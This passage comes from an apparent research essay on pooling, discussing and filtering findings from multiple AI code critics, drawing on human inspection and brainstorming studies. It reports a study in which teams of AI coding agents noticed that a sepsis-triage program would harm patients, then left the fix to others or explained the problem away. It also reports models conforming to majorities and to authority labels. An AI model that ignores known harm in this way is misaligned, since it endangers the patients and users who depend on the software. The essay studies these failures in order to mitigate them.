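How much a second reading adds also depends on the kind of error. For errors that a critic finds reliably, rereading mostly adds noise. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had several models scan the same JavaScript code for security holes five times each. Across all the models, they found 158 of the holes on a reference list produced by Snyk's own scanner. Of these, 134 turned up in all five scans and the other 24 in one to four. Five scans found only 3% to 14% more of the listed holes than an average single scan, whereas Dong's eight readings nearly tripled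 recall. The models' reports of holes not on the list were much less stable, and nearly half of them appeared in only one scan. Some may have been real holes that Snyk's scanner had missed, but many were probably false alarms.

### Fair and unfair second readings

Repeated readings can find additional errors only if they differ. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt produces nearly the same critique each time, and pooling eight of these critiques adds little to the first.

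Dong ran into this by accident, because the software that sent the requests set the temperature to 0 for critics from the same company as the model that wrote the code. One of these critics changed its verdict between readings on only three of the 110 faulty programs. Seven extra readings added 1.8 points to its recall, compared with 19.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Since the two critics differed in both model and temperature, Dong couldn't say how much of the gap was due to each.

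A comparison between meetings and second readings at temperature 0 would be biased in favour of the meetings. Critics in a meeting receive new text, which can change their answers, while the control critics would receive the same prompt and repeat their first answers.

The instructions matter just as much. Dong added one sentence to the critic's rules, telling it to look for whatever the visible tests did not cover. On 56 of the faulty programs, a single reading then flagged 25 instead of 10. It may also have flagged more correct programs, but the data were inconclusive. If the prompt for a meeting contains a similar hint and the prompt for the second reading doesn't, the hint could account for the meeting's entire advantage.

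Showing a critic its first critique and demanding more is also a mistake. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review raised the average number of true errors found per piece of work from 2.64 to 3.03, but raised false alarms from 5.23 to 8.47. Each extra true error came with about eight extra false alarms, compared with about two per true error in the first round. The paper's explanation is that the critic has already reported the easy errors and starts to invent problems when it has to find new ones. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review pass also lowered the share of findings that were true, from 26.2% to 21.0%, without finding more true errors.

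Dong's fresh readings show no such deterioration. Recall rose by about 1.6 or 1.7 points for each additional point of false alarms, whether the critic had read the programs twice or eight times. The studies scored their critics differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a fair second reading should start from a prompt with no record of what the critic has already found.

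### What a meeting of AI critics has to beat

Suppose four copies of GPT-5.6 Terra read each program once, then see one another's findings and respond. To respond properly, each copy has to reread the program along with the other copies' findings, so this round takes at least as much compute as four more readings. The fair comparison is therefore with eight independent readings on Dong's curve.

Four readings flagged about 21% of the faulty programs and 11% of the correct ones. (Dong doesn't state these figures directly, but they follow from a comparison with another critic.) Eight readings flagged 30% of the faulty programs and 16% of the correct ones. To match eight readings, the meeting would have to raise the number of faulty programs flagged from about 23 to 33, a net gain of ten. If it lost 5% of what the critics brought to it, as the Maryland teams did, it would need to flag about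 11 new faulty programs. If it lost 32%, as Grünbacher's students did, it would need about 17.

A meeting that found fewer errors than the four extra readings could still be worthwhile if it removed enough false alarms, since those readings wrongly flag another five in every hundred correct programs. But if an experiment compared the meeting's report only with the original four readings, even one net new error would count as a success for discussion.

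## Why groups drop true findings

Reviewers sometimes find an error, want it repaired and still leave it out of their joint report. Social psychologists call this kind of shortfall process loss, a term they take from Ivan Steiner (1972). In Steiner's account, as *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* summarises it, you can estimate the most a group could achieve if you know its members' resources and the demands of the task. This is the group's potential productivity, and groups usually fall short of it:

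actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

*Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) uses a later formula that also adds process gains. It has the same form as the count of errors in the file-server meeting.

A group's potential depends on the task. In brainstorming, where people try to list as many ideas as possible, it is all the different ideas the members would produce separately. When a group has to settle on one answer, its potential is what its best member would achieve alone. Looking for errors resembles brainstorming, since findings can be pooled. Experiments on choosing one answer can still show how members influence one another, but we can't use their loss rates to estimate how many true findings a review team would drop.

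Process loss covers both the errors people would have found alone but miss when working together, and the errors they find and then drop. Brainstorming research mostly helps explain the missed errors, and research on how groups share information helps explain the dropped ones.

### Waiting, relying on others and fear of judgement

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes how Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958. Twelve groups of four brainstormed together for 12 minutes on each problem, and 48 people did the same alone. The researchers sorted the 48 at random into twelve sets of four, combined each set's ideas and counted duplicates only once. These "nominal groups", the model for the nominal teams of inspection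 research, produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups. Nominal groups did better in 18 of the 22 such comparisons made by 1987. The other four found no difference, and all of them used groups of two.

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. In one, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some were told that their ideas would be assessed individually, and others that the ideas of four boys would be assessed together. If group members try less hard because nobody can tell who contributed what, individual assessment should close most of the gap between real and nominal groups. It raised the average from 24 ideas to 32 in real groups, but also from 65 to 84 in nominal groups, so the gap remained. The real groups also had fewer good ideas, averaging two or three compared with six to 13 for the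 nominal groups.

Relying on others may matter more in inspections than in brainstorming. Diehl and Stroebe pointed out that suggesting ideas takes little effort, and that people have more reason to leave work to others when the work is hard. Searching a 24-page requirements document is much harder than suggesting ideas. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Petty, people produced more ideas when they believed that each group member had a different object to think about than when they believed that everyone had the same one. Parnas and Weiss's questionnaires, which gave each reviewer separate questions to answer, should have had a similar effect.

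To test whether fear of judgement reduces output, Diehl and Stroebe had 36 psychology students brainstorm alone. Students who expected no evaluation averaged about 47 ideas per topic. The average fell to about 26 when students believed judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or other students would watch a recording. Fear therefore reduces output, but it did not explain why groups do worse. If companions already inhibit group members, the threat of outside evaluation should reduce output less in groups than among people working alone. In an experiment with 64 students, Diehl and Stroebe found no significant difference between the two reductions, but with only two groups in each condition, they could easily have missed a real difference.

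Brainstorming rules also forbid criticism, while members of an inspection meeting are supposed to judge one another's findings. Reviewers may therefore stay quiet out of fear more often than brainstormers do, as Parnas and Weiss suspected.

Having to wait to speak had the largest effect. Diehl and Stroebe put some students in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member of their group was speaking. Some of these students could speak only when all the lights were off, while others could ignore the lights. Each condition had three groups of four.

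| Condition | Had to wait for others | Heard others' ideas | Different ideas per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Students who had to wait to speak produced about half as many ideas as those who didn't, whether or not they could hear the others. They didn't run out of time, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the groups that met. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can keep only a few ideas in mind, and that holding on to them prevents new ones from forming. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a thesis on 171 students in groups of three, also found that less waiting led to significantly more ideas, while outside evaluation had no significant adverse effect.

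In an inspection meeting, waiting to speak probably prevents new findings more than it causes reviewers to lose existing ones. A reviewer who wrote an error down beforehand won't forget it while a colleague talks, but a new suspicion that arises in the meeting is as easy to lose as an idea in a brainstorming session.

### Findings that only one member can raise

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) studied what happens in a meeting to information that people already have. Groups of four students chose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities and the other two had four each. When every member had read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

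In another condition, the researchers divided A's eight good qualities so that each member read about only two of them. All four members read about every good quality of candidate B, but each read about only one of B's four bad qualities. Together they had enough information to see that A was best. But the groups tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred at the start, and the members' later recall showed that discussion had done little to correct their impressions of the candidates.

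Stasser and Titus attributed this to a bias in what people mention. Members tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already favour. A fact that several people know is also more likely to come up, because any of them can mention it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 70% chance of raising it. The fact then goes unmentioned 30% of the time if one person knows it, 9% of the time if two people do and about 3% of the time if three do.

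If the same arithmetic holds for errors, groups will lose findings that only one reviewer made far more often than findings that several reviewers share, even when nobody argues against them. Losses in the student inspections followed this pattern. A moderator can easily remedy this part of the problem by collecting everyone's written list and putting every item on the agenda. In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of their discussion on what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

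A group can also hear a correct answer and reject it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe an experiment in which Torrance gave a problem to three-person US Air Force crews. Crews failed to adopt the correct solution in one case out of ten when the pilot, who had the highest status, had found it beforehand, and in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest, had found it. Groups also often prefer a majority's wrong answer to a minority's right one. They are less likely to do this when everyone can see that a solution is correct as soon as someone states it. A test that makes a program fail is usually that convincing, but C's objection to the path test in the file server requires the others to think through an unusual case.

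### Meetings with a shared written list

*Improving Software Inspections with Group Process Support* tested some of these ideas in an experiment with thirty groups of students who inspected software. Ten groups held an ordinary face-to-face meeting. Another ten did the same but wrote their findings on large sheets of paper that everyone could see. In the last ten, members typed their findings at the same time into a shared list that updated automatically on every screen.

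The electronic groups found the most errors. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students what had helped or hindered them. Members of the ordinary meetings reported significantly more domination by one or a few people than members of the electronic groups did, and recordings of the sessions supported their reports. These members also reported more sidetracking than members of either kind of group that had a list. A visible list seems to have encouraged people to move on to new errors instead of lingering on one.

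The electronic groups reported more information overload and more difficulty taking in one another's contributions. The ordinary groups reported the strongest sense of synergy, even though they did not find the most errors. The researchers inferred that the electronic groups might owe their lead to smaller process losses rather than to more inspiration from one another. This is plausible, but it relies on what students noticed about their own meetings. For example, the survey found no significant difference in waiting, but Diehl and Stroebe's students said they had enough time even though waiting was halving their output.

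Members of the electronic groups seldom used the system to ask about one another's entries, so the most successful of the three meetings probably had the least discussion. In practice it was close to pooling, except that members could see the list. The experiment had no groups whose members worked entirely apart, so it can't show whether seeing the list helped.

Lowry, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Toward Building Self-Sustaining Groups in PCR-based Tasks through Implicit Coordination*, trained 439 novices to look for usability problems, such as confusing menus, by checking a program's interface against a short list of rules. The participants worked in groups of three or six. In some groups, members searched separately without seeing one another's work. In others, software displayed every member's entries, but members could not discuss them.

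People who saw the entries duplicated less of one another's work, and the difference was greater in groups of six. The groups without the software also had more work to do overall. Lowry and colleagues argued that this kind of search differs from brainstorming, because reviewers compare an interface with known patterns and don't need other people's ideas for inspiration. They use the list only to see what they no longer have to report.

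A group that produces fewer duplicate findings doesn't necessarily find more errors. Avoiding duplicates also matters less for AI critics, since a program can easily merge them. Duplicates can even be useful, because two independent reports of the same flaw are some evidence that it is real. If the second critic has already seen the first one's report, its agreement is weaker evidence.

### How models come to agree

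AI critics can avoid waiting, because they can all write at the same time and finish their lists before reading anyone else's. But models often change their answers after reading what other models have written, so a finding can disappear even if no model fears judgement as the students did.

Four studies from 2026 are relevant, although none asked critics to list the errors in a finished piece of work. Models chose answers to questions in two of the studies, wrote research proposals in another, and built software in the fourth.

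*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu et al., 2026) compared 500 human group chats with several thousand discussions among three small or medium-sized models. The main task was a version of the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each member answered alone before the discussion. A group had a process loss if its members' average final score was lower than the best initial score among them. This happened in 48% of the human groups and in 22% to 41% of the model groups, depending on the models. When only one of the three models started with the right answer, it happened in 46% to 51% of the groups.

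Model groups therefore did no worse than human groups on this measure, but they followed the majority more and settled on an answer earlier. The closest counterpart to a lone finding in this task is a card that only one member chose at first. Human groups almost always included such a card in one of their early submitted answers, while model groups often never included it. Such a card may be a wrong choice, so leaving it out is not always a loss. Tak and colleagues also tried remedies from research on human groups, such as revealing every member's initial answer when the discussion began. These improved the results modestly but did not solve the problem.

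Omissions by AI critics are easy to prevent, because a program can copy every initial finding into the report, whatever the critics discuss. It is harder to prevent critics from withdrawing true findings once they have read the others' opinions.

Batra and colleagues examined these changes of mind with three copies of the same model, using three different models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. In the control condition, each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. The researchers then calculated how many independent voters the three copies were worth. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness, the number is

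n = 3/(1 + 2ρ).

Three copies count as three voters if their mistakes are unrelated (correlation ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, they were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each reflected alone. These figures imply a ρ of about 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. After the twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose copies reflected alone.

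Most of this agreement came from the minority joining the majority. When two copies started with one answer and the third with another, and all three agreed after three rounds, they chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The majority is often right, so many of these changes were improvements. But the same process would tend to remove a true finding that only one critic made.

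The researchers also looked at when a copy changed its answer. They made it answer right after it read the other copies' messages, before it could write any reasoning. Among copies that went on to change their answers in debate, this immediate answer already matched the new one in 65%, 52% and 48% of cases in the three models, compared with 22%, 35% and 13% under solo reflection. A critic that withdraws a finding may therefore write its reason after its answer has already changed. A plausible explanation in the transcript doesn't prove that another critic refuted the finding.

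These experiments used questions with a fixed set of options, and the number of independent voters matters most when a group votes. Findings that the critics record before they talk stay independent. But once the critics have read one another's messages, their agreement about which findings are false may be little stronger evidence than one critic's opinion.

### Authority among AI agents

In human groups, the person who dominates often has the highest rank. Batra and colleagues tested whether rank also influences models. They showed three models a message from another agent and added a description of that agent. Calling the agent a tenured professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied the odds that a model would prefer the agent's answer by about 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. These factors are converted from the published changes in log-probability. Giving the agent a strong track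 record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds by about 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7. A developer who tells critics that one of them is especially reliable should therefore expect the others to move towards its opinions, even when it is wrong about a finding.

But models also favour answers labelled as their own, so they do not simply defer to others. When the researchers relabelled another copy's message as the model's own earlier answer, the odds of the model choosing the answer in that message rose two- to fourfold.

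Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that authority can also narrow the range of what a group produces. Their agents discussed 20 research topics and wrote more than 10,000 proposals, one per discussion. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of texts contains. Leaderless groups of agents in the role of junior researchers scored 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, and groups led by a senior expert were nearly as uniform. The experts' proposals were rated higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the juniors'. Expertise alone didn't cause the uniformity, because when the agents talked as equals, those in senior roles produced more varied proposals than those in junior roles.

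Groups of seven agents produced only slightly more distinct ideas than groups of three. The Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. Multiplied by group size, that is about 3.1 distinct ideas for three agents and 3.3 for seven.

These numbers don't measure how many errors a group of critics would drop. Each discussion had to end in a single proposal, so the agents had to discard most of their ideas, which critics who produce a list don't have to do. Chen and colleagues also compared ways of organising a discussion with each other, not with pooled independent agents. *Beyond Brainstorming*, an earlier paper by the same group (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025), found that discussion among several agents produced better proposals than one agent that revised its own work. But one agent is a much lower standard than a group's potential, in Steiner's sense.

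### Errors that agents notice and leave to others

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would act on a problem if they were alone fail to act when others are present. It compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

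With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the remaining two. To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than a single agent did.

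The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these differences explained. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 18 points when comparing runs in which agents had tested to the same extent, to 17 after also accounting for whether anyone had noticed the harm, and to 4 after adding attempts to fix it. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from agents that saw a problem and did nothing about it. In some transcripts, they treated it as another agent's responsibility or explained it away.

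The evidence has two weaknesses. The model that judged the agents' behaviour from the transcripts had information about how well each program had performed, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation also fits less well on a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one of the five models.

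Adding group chats or several forms of review, including having coders review one another's code, often failed to close the gap. Giving one coder responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, worked better. Combining this with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably.

Unlike these coders, critics who each review an entire program have no assigned part to stay within. Specialised critics, such as the agents in Anthropic's review service, are more like the coders. One looking for security holes might notice a faulty calculation and leave it for another to report. Pooling their findings would not prevent this, because no critic would have listed the error. The problem doesn't depend on discussion, since the coders in the basic team couldn't message one another. Developers can probably reduce it by telling every specialised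 critic to report any flaw it notices, even outside its specialty.

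## Separating true errors from false alarms

The best argument for meetings is that they can remove false alarms, as the file-server meeting did with three of the five in the pool. Pooling keeps them all, and someone has to check each one. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how curl, an open-source project, permanently closed its programme of rewards for security bug reports. AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, so reviewers had to read more than 20 reports for each real bug.

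### Judging findings is a different task from making them

Three researchers in the 1990s argued that groups are better at judging reported errors than at finding new ones. *Validating the Defect Detection Performance Advantage of Group Designs for Software Reviews* (Land, Sauer and Jeffery, 1997) reported a laboratory experiment with program code, and Land, Jeffery and Sauer (1997) reported a replication under the same main title. According to Grünbacher and colleagues, this research found that meetings were clearly better than individuals at telling true errors from false alarms. *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews* (Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues, 2000) then used theories of group performance to explain the results of reviews, and identified the expertise of individual members as the main influence on how well a review performs. On this view, reviewers should search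 alone and meet only to judge what they have found.

The argument makes sense because teams combine their members' work differently when finding errors than when judging findings. A team can pool different findings, but each one is either a true error or a false alarm, so when members disagree about it, some of them can correct the others. If three reviewers each judge 70% of findings correctly and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote without discussion will be right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

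Other experiments suggest that groups judge well. In two described by Medical Xpress (2015), people watched videos and guessed whether the speakers were lying. Groups of three were right more often than individuals, but still only 61.7% and 60.3% of the time. In the Hawaii study, *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, meetings also reduced false alarms.

### Voting on the pooled list

Grünbacher and colleagues built a tool for meetings in which reviewers only judge findings. Each reviewer first searches the document alone, and a moderator merges the findings into one list. Each team member then scores every finding from 1 (not an error) to 5 (a major error). The software combines the scores and uses traffic-light signals to show how closely the members agree. If the scores are close, the team moves on. If they are far apart, the moderator starts a spoken discussion, and the team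 has to agree on a score. The team drops findings that score below a set threshold as false alarms.

The researchers tested the tool with 37 computer science students in seven teams, who inspected a 47-page requirements document with more than 90 known errors. On average, the meetings removed 15.5% of the false alarms and lost 2.7% of the true errors. Most of that loss came from one team, which dropped 15.6% of its true errors and 30.1% of its false alarms. Four teams lost no true errors, and the other two lost less than 2% each.

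Most of the false alarms remained after the meeting. The published percentages imply that about 61% of an average team's findings were false alarms. The meeting would therefore remove about nine of the 61 false alarms and one of the 39 true errors from a list of 100 findings, raising the share of true errors from 39% to only about 42%. Grünbacher and colleagues suggest that errors in requirements are hard to define. Findings about the document's introductory chapter were harder to judge than findings about its diagrams.

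The researchers also tried replacing the discussion with a rule that dropped every finding whose average score was below a fixed threshold, and tested thresholds from 1.34 to 3. This separated true errors from false alarms about as well as the meetings did and shortened the session from 100 minutes to 80. The benefit may therefore come mostly from having several people judge each finding rather than from their discussion.

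The tool's loss of 2.7% is far below the 32.2% that teams lost in the earlier paper-based meetings, but the comparison is rough because the paper-based teams also had to look for new errors. The simpler task could account for much of the improvement. We also don't know whether the tool removed more false alarms than the paper-based meetings did, because the researchers had no detailed data on false alarms from those meetings.

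### How strict the threshold should be

Suppose the three critics of the file-server program score all 11 pooled findings in the same way. The six true errors get average scores of 5, 4.3, 4, 3.3, 3 and 2.3, and the five false alarms get 3.3, 2.3, 2.3, 1.7 and 1.3. Each false alarm left in the report wastes ten minutes of a programmer's time. The last two columns give the total time lost, in minutes, if each true error dropped from the report wastes 15 minutes or an hour.

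| Drop findings that average below | True errors kept | False alarms kept | Cost if a lost error costs 15 minutes | Cost if a lost error costs an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 6 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 70 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 45 | 180 |

A threshold of 2 is safe here because it removes only false alarms. Raising it to 2.5 removes two more false alarms but also a true error. The higher threshold is better if missing that error would waste less than the 20 minutes it takes to check the two false alarms.

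The same reasoning gives a rule for a single finding. Let p be the probability that it is a true error, L the cost of losing a true error and F the cost of keeping a false alarm. The report should include the finding if pL is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently if

p > F/(F + L).

If F is ten minutes and L is an hour, the team should keep any finding with more than a 14% chance of being true. If L is only 15 minutes, the cutoff rises to 40%. So when an error would be serious, a team should often keep the finding even if most of its members doubt it.

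But an average score is a poor estimate of p. The true error that averaged 2.3 is error 6, the faulty path test. C gave it a 5, while A and B thought the test was sound and each gave it a 1. One of the false alarms has the same average, from scores of 2, 2 and 3. A threshold on the average treats the two findings alike, but Grünbacher's tool would send error 6 to discussion because its scores are far apart. C could then show the others that the program opens a file in "/safedir-old". The meeting could still drop the finding if C gave in, as happened in the original example.

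The choice of threshold can also change which critic looks best. Dong compared GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using eight readings from each. When the threshold counted only problems serious enough to block a program, Terra flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and Sonnet 3.6%. When it counted any reported problem, Terra flagged 34.5% and Sonnet 59.1%. Sonnet's false-alarm rate also rose from 3.3% to 34.0%, so the change mostly moved Sonnet from very strict to very lenient.

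### Why a majority rule is hardest on lone findings

A report that keeps only errors found independently by at least two of three critics loses every error that only one critic found. It loses a larger share of the errors that are hard to find. Suppose each critic independently finds a given error with probability q. The pool contains the error with probability 1 − (1 − q)³, and the majority report contains it with probability 3q² − 2q³. For an easy error with q = 0.8, these probabilities are 99% and 90%. For a hard one with q = 0.2, they are 49% and 10%. The majority rule therefore discards about a tenth of the easy errors in the pool and nearly four-fifths of the hard ones.

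In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI critics look for faulty steps in 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems, where human experts had already marked the faulty steps. Of the steps flagged by majority vote, 86% to 93% were really faulty (precision). But majority voting found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps (recall), because the critics seldom flagged exactly the same step. Pooling every step that any critic flagged kept most of the benefit of having several critics.

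Majority votes discard fewer true errors when critics judge the same thing. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three models grade 1,000 proofs as pass or fail, using a correct solution for comparison. When one objection was enough to fail a proof, the models caught about 93% of the bad proofs and wrongly failed 22% of the good ones. When two models had to object, they caught about 84% and wrongly failed 9%. These rates are derived from Grayzel's published scores. The majority rule missed only about a tenth of the bad proofs that the one-objection rule caught, partly because the models could object to different steps and still agree that the proof was bad.

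It therefore matters whether critics vote before or after they see a finding. A and B may have overlooked error 6 but still recognise it once C points it out. Voting on the pooled list lets them do so, while counting how many critics independently found the error treats every oversight as a vote against it.

### Models that merge or filter reviews

Developers can also ask one model to judge the pooled list. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected up to ten independent model reviews of each of 1,000 code changes from open-source projects. They then gave all the reviews of each change to a model told to keep the valid points, discard the mistakes and write a single review. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall rose from 13.9% for one review to 30.4% for ten merged ones. Most of the improvement came from the first five reviews.

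The published scores imply that merging the ten reviews left precision at about 17%, so the merged review still contained about five false alarms for every true finding. Without the plain union of the ten reviews for comparison, we can't tell how many true findings the merging step discarded.

Zeng and colleagues also examined 100 false alarms from single reviews by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that 48% came from ignoring the surrounding code. For example, a critic warned that a value might have the wrong type, although the same code change had explicitly set the correct type. A merging model that reads only the reviews would have trouble detecting such a mistake. Some of the false alarms may also have been real flaws, since the benchmark mainly listed flaws that human reviewers had raised.

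Filters that read the code can remove many more false alarms, but they can also discard real holes. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared three filters on 848 suspected security holes in add-ons for AI agents. One was a fixed rule that removed two harmless patterns. The other two were AI judges. One judge saw a few lines around each suspected hole, and the other saw the whole function. The published precision and recall give the following numbers for every 100 real holes in the list.

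| Filter | Real holes kept | False alarms kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 99.7 | 138 |
| AI judge, nearby lines | 90.5 | 60 |
| AI judge, whole function | 63.5 | 32 |

Replacing the fixed rule with the judge that saw nearby lines removes eight or nine false alarms for every real vulnerability lost. Switching from that judge to the one that saw the whole function removes only about one more false alarm for each additional vulnerability lost, which would be a bad trade-off for nearly any security team. The researchers didn't rely on any of these filters and checked every case by hand.

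Other studies of AI filters for warnings from conventional bug-finding software show a similar tension. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), filters based on two models cut the false-alarm rate by 78% to 87%. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best filter classified 93% to 94% of an industrial company's warnings correctly, but its recall was below the 90% the company expected, so people had to keep checking.

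A filter's decisions can also be hard to verify, because experts disagree about what counts as an error. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five experts judged 24 reported mismatches between programs and their documentation. A majority called 15 genuine and seven false, and the experts were tied on the other two. An AI verifier agreed with the majority on 15 of the 22 that weren't tied, which is no better than calling everything genuine. Used as a filter, it would have removed four of the seven false alarms and four of the 15 true errors.

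### Filters that require evidence

A filter can require stronger evidence than another opinion, such as a practical test. *Refute-or-Promote* reports an extreme case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security hole, even though some of them had been instructed to argue against it. A single practical test showed that the hole did not exist.

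*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) describes a filter for false alarms. A model that rejects a program must also write a corrected version. The filter then runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that another model wrote from the specification. If the original passes and the correction either behaves identically or fails, the filter treats the objection as a false alarm. If the original fails and the correction passes, the filter keeps the objection. If both fail, the model can reconsider up to twice.

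On one set of programming problems, this cut the average share of correct programs that five models wrongly rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the share of faulty programs they accepted rose only from about 3.7% to 4.6%. But the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which most programmers don't have for new code. Every faulty program in Dong's main experiment had already passed its visible tests, so a filter that relied only on those would have discarded every true finding.

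Demanding conclusive evidence can greatly reduce recall. *ProofPatch* (2026) checked whether mathematical statements written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, matched the original text. When it accepted only a counterexample or a contradiction as evidence, it flagged 47 statements, two of them wrongly. But even with looser evidence, it found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those it missed were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the text, which no counterexample could reveal.

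A citation is a weaker requirement. A program can check that a quoted line exists, which removes findings about code that isn't there, but it can't check whether the critic understood the line. Dong tested a related check on scientific reports, which required every number to point to its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own records, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. An AI critic flagged 23 of those 25. The critic also flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be correct, but eight of those flags identified real flaws that Dong had introduced by accident.

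### A filter is different from a discussion

A filter decides which findings in the pooled list to keep. The critics never hear one another's arguments, so they can't talk one another out of true findings or inspire new ones. A pure filter therefore has no meeting gains. If it discards a share l of the true errors in the pool, the report contains the remaining 1 − l. Developers can estimate l by saving the discarded findings and checking a sample. In a discussion, critics can add findings, withdraw them or, as Qiu and Gill observed, confirm one another's weak ones.

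Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same initial critiques. In the first, one model received the solution and all the critiques and was told to verify and merge the critiques. It could also fill gaps, so it was not purely a filter. In the second, the critics argued in turn under a moderator that could not see the solution. A finding entered the joint report if a majority endorsed it or nobody contested it, so a finding from one critic could be included without support from the others.

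| Panel | Recall, one model merges | Recall, critics discuss | Precision, one model merges | Precision, critics discuss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading models | 82.3% | 87.1% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| The same without GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| Five large open models | 71.3% | 75.0% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| Five smaller open models | 71.3% | 77.4% | 82.9% | 78.3% |

In three of the four panels, discussion caught more true errors, while the merging model raised fewer false alarms. This is the opposite of what you would expect if discussion helped mainly by removing false alarms. With the smaller open models, discussion flagged about six more of every 100 faulty steps than merging did, and about five more of every 100 correct ones. Discussion also cost nearly twice as much in a separate test with three copies of one model. The merging approach depended more on which model did the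 merging, so a developer who chooses it needs a model that judges critiques well.

A meeting between critics may produce a report with fewer false alarms than the raw pool, but still do worse than the same pool after a filter that takes no more compute than the meeting. False alarms are therefore a reason to check the pooled findings, but not necessarily to have the critics discuss them.

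## Different critics and shared blind spots

Votes and filters can only remove findings, so unless the critics discuss their work, the final report can't have higher recall than the pool. How much the pool finds depends on how good each critic is and on how often the critics miss the same errors.

If each of k critics finds any given error with probability p, independently of the others, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The pool's expected recall is therefore

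1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If critics find errors independently of one another, three that each find 30% of the errors would find 65.7% between them, and ten would find 97%. *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) uses a version of this calculation for human reviewers and notes that it assumes independence.

The formula also treats every error as equally hard to find. Suppose each critic has a 55% chance of finding each error in the easy half and a 5% chance of finding each one in the hard half. Its average recall is still 30%. But three such critics together find about 91% of the easy errors and 14% of the hard ones, or 52.6% overall. Ten critics find nearly all the easy errors but only 40% of the hard ones, so their pooled recall is 70% instead of the 97% given by the formula.

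These critics never communicate, and they succeed or fail independently on any given error. But an error that one critic misses is probably a hard one, so the next critic will probably miss it too.

### Why independent work doesn't prevent shared failures

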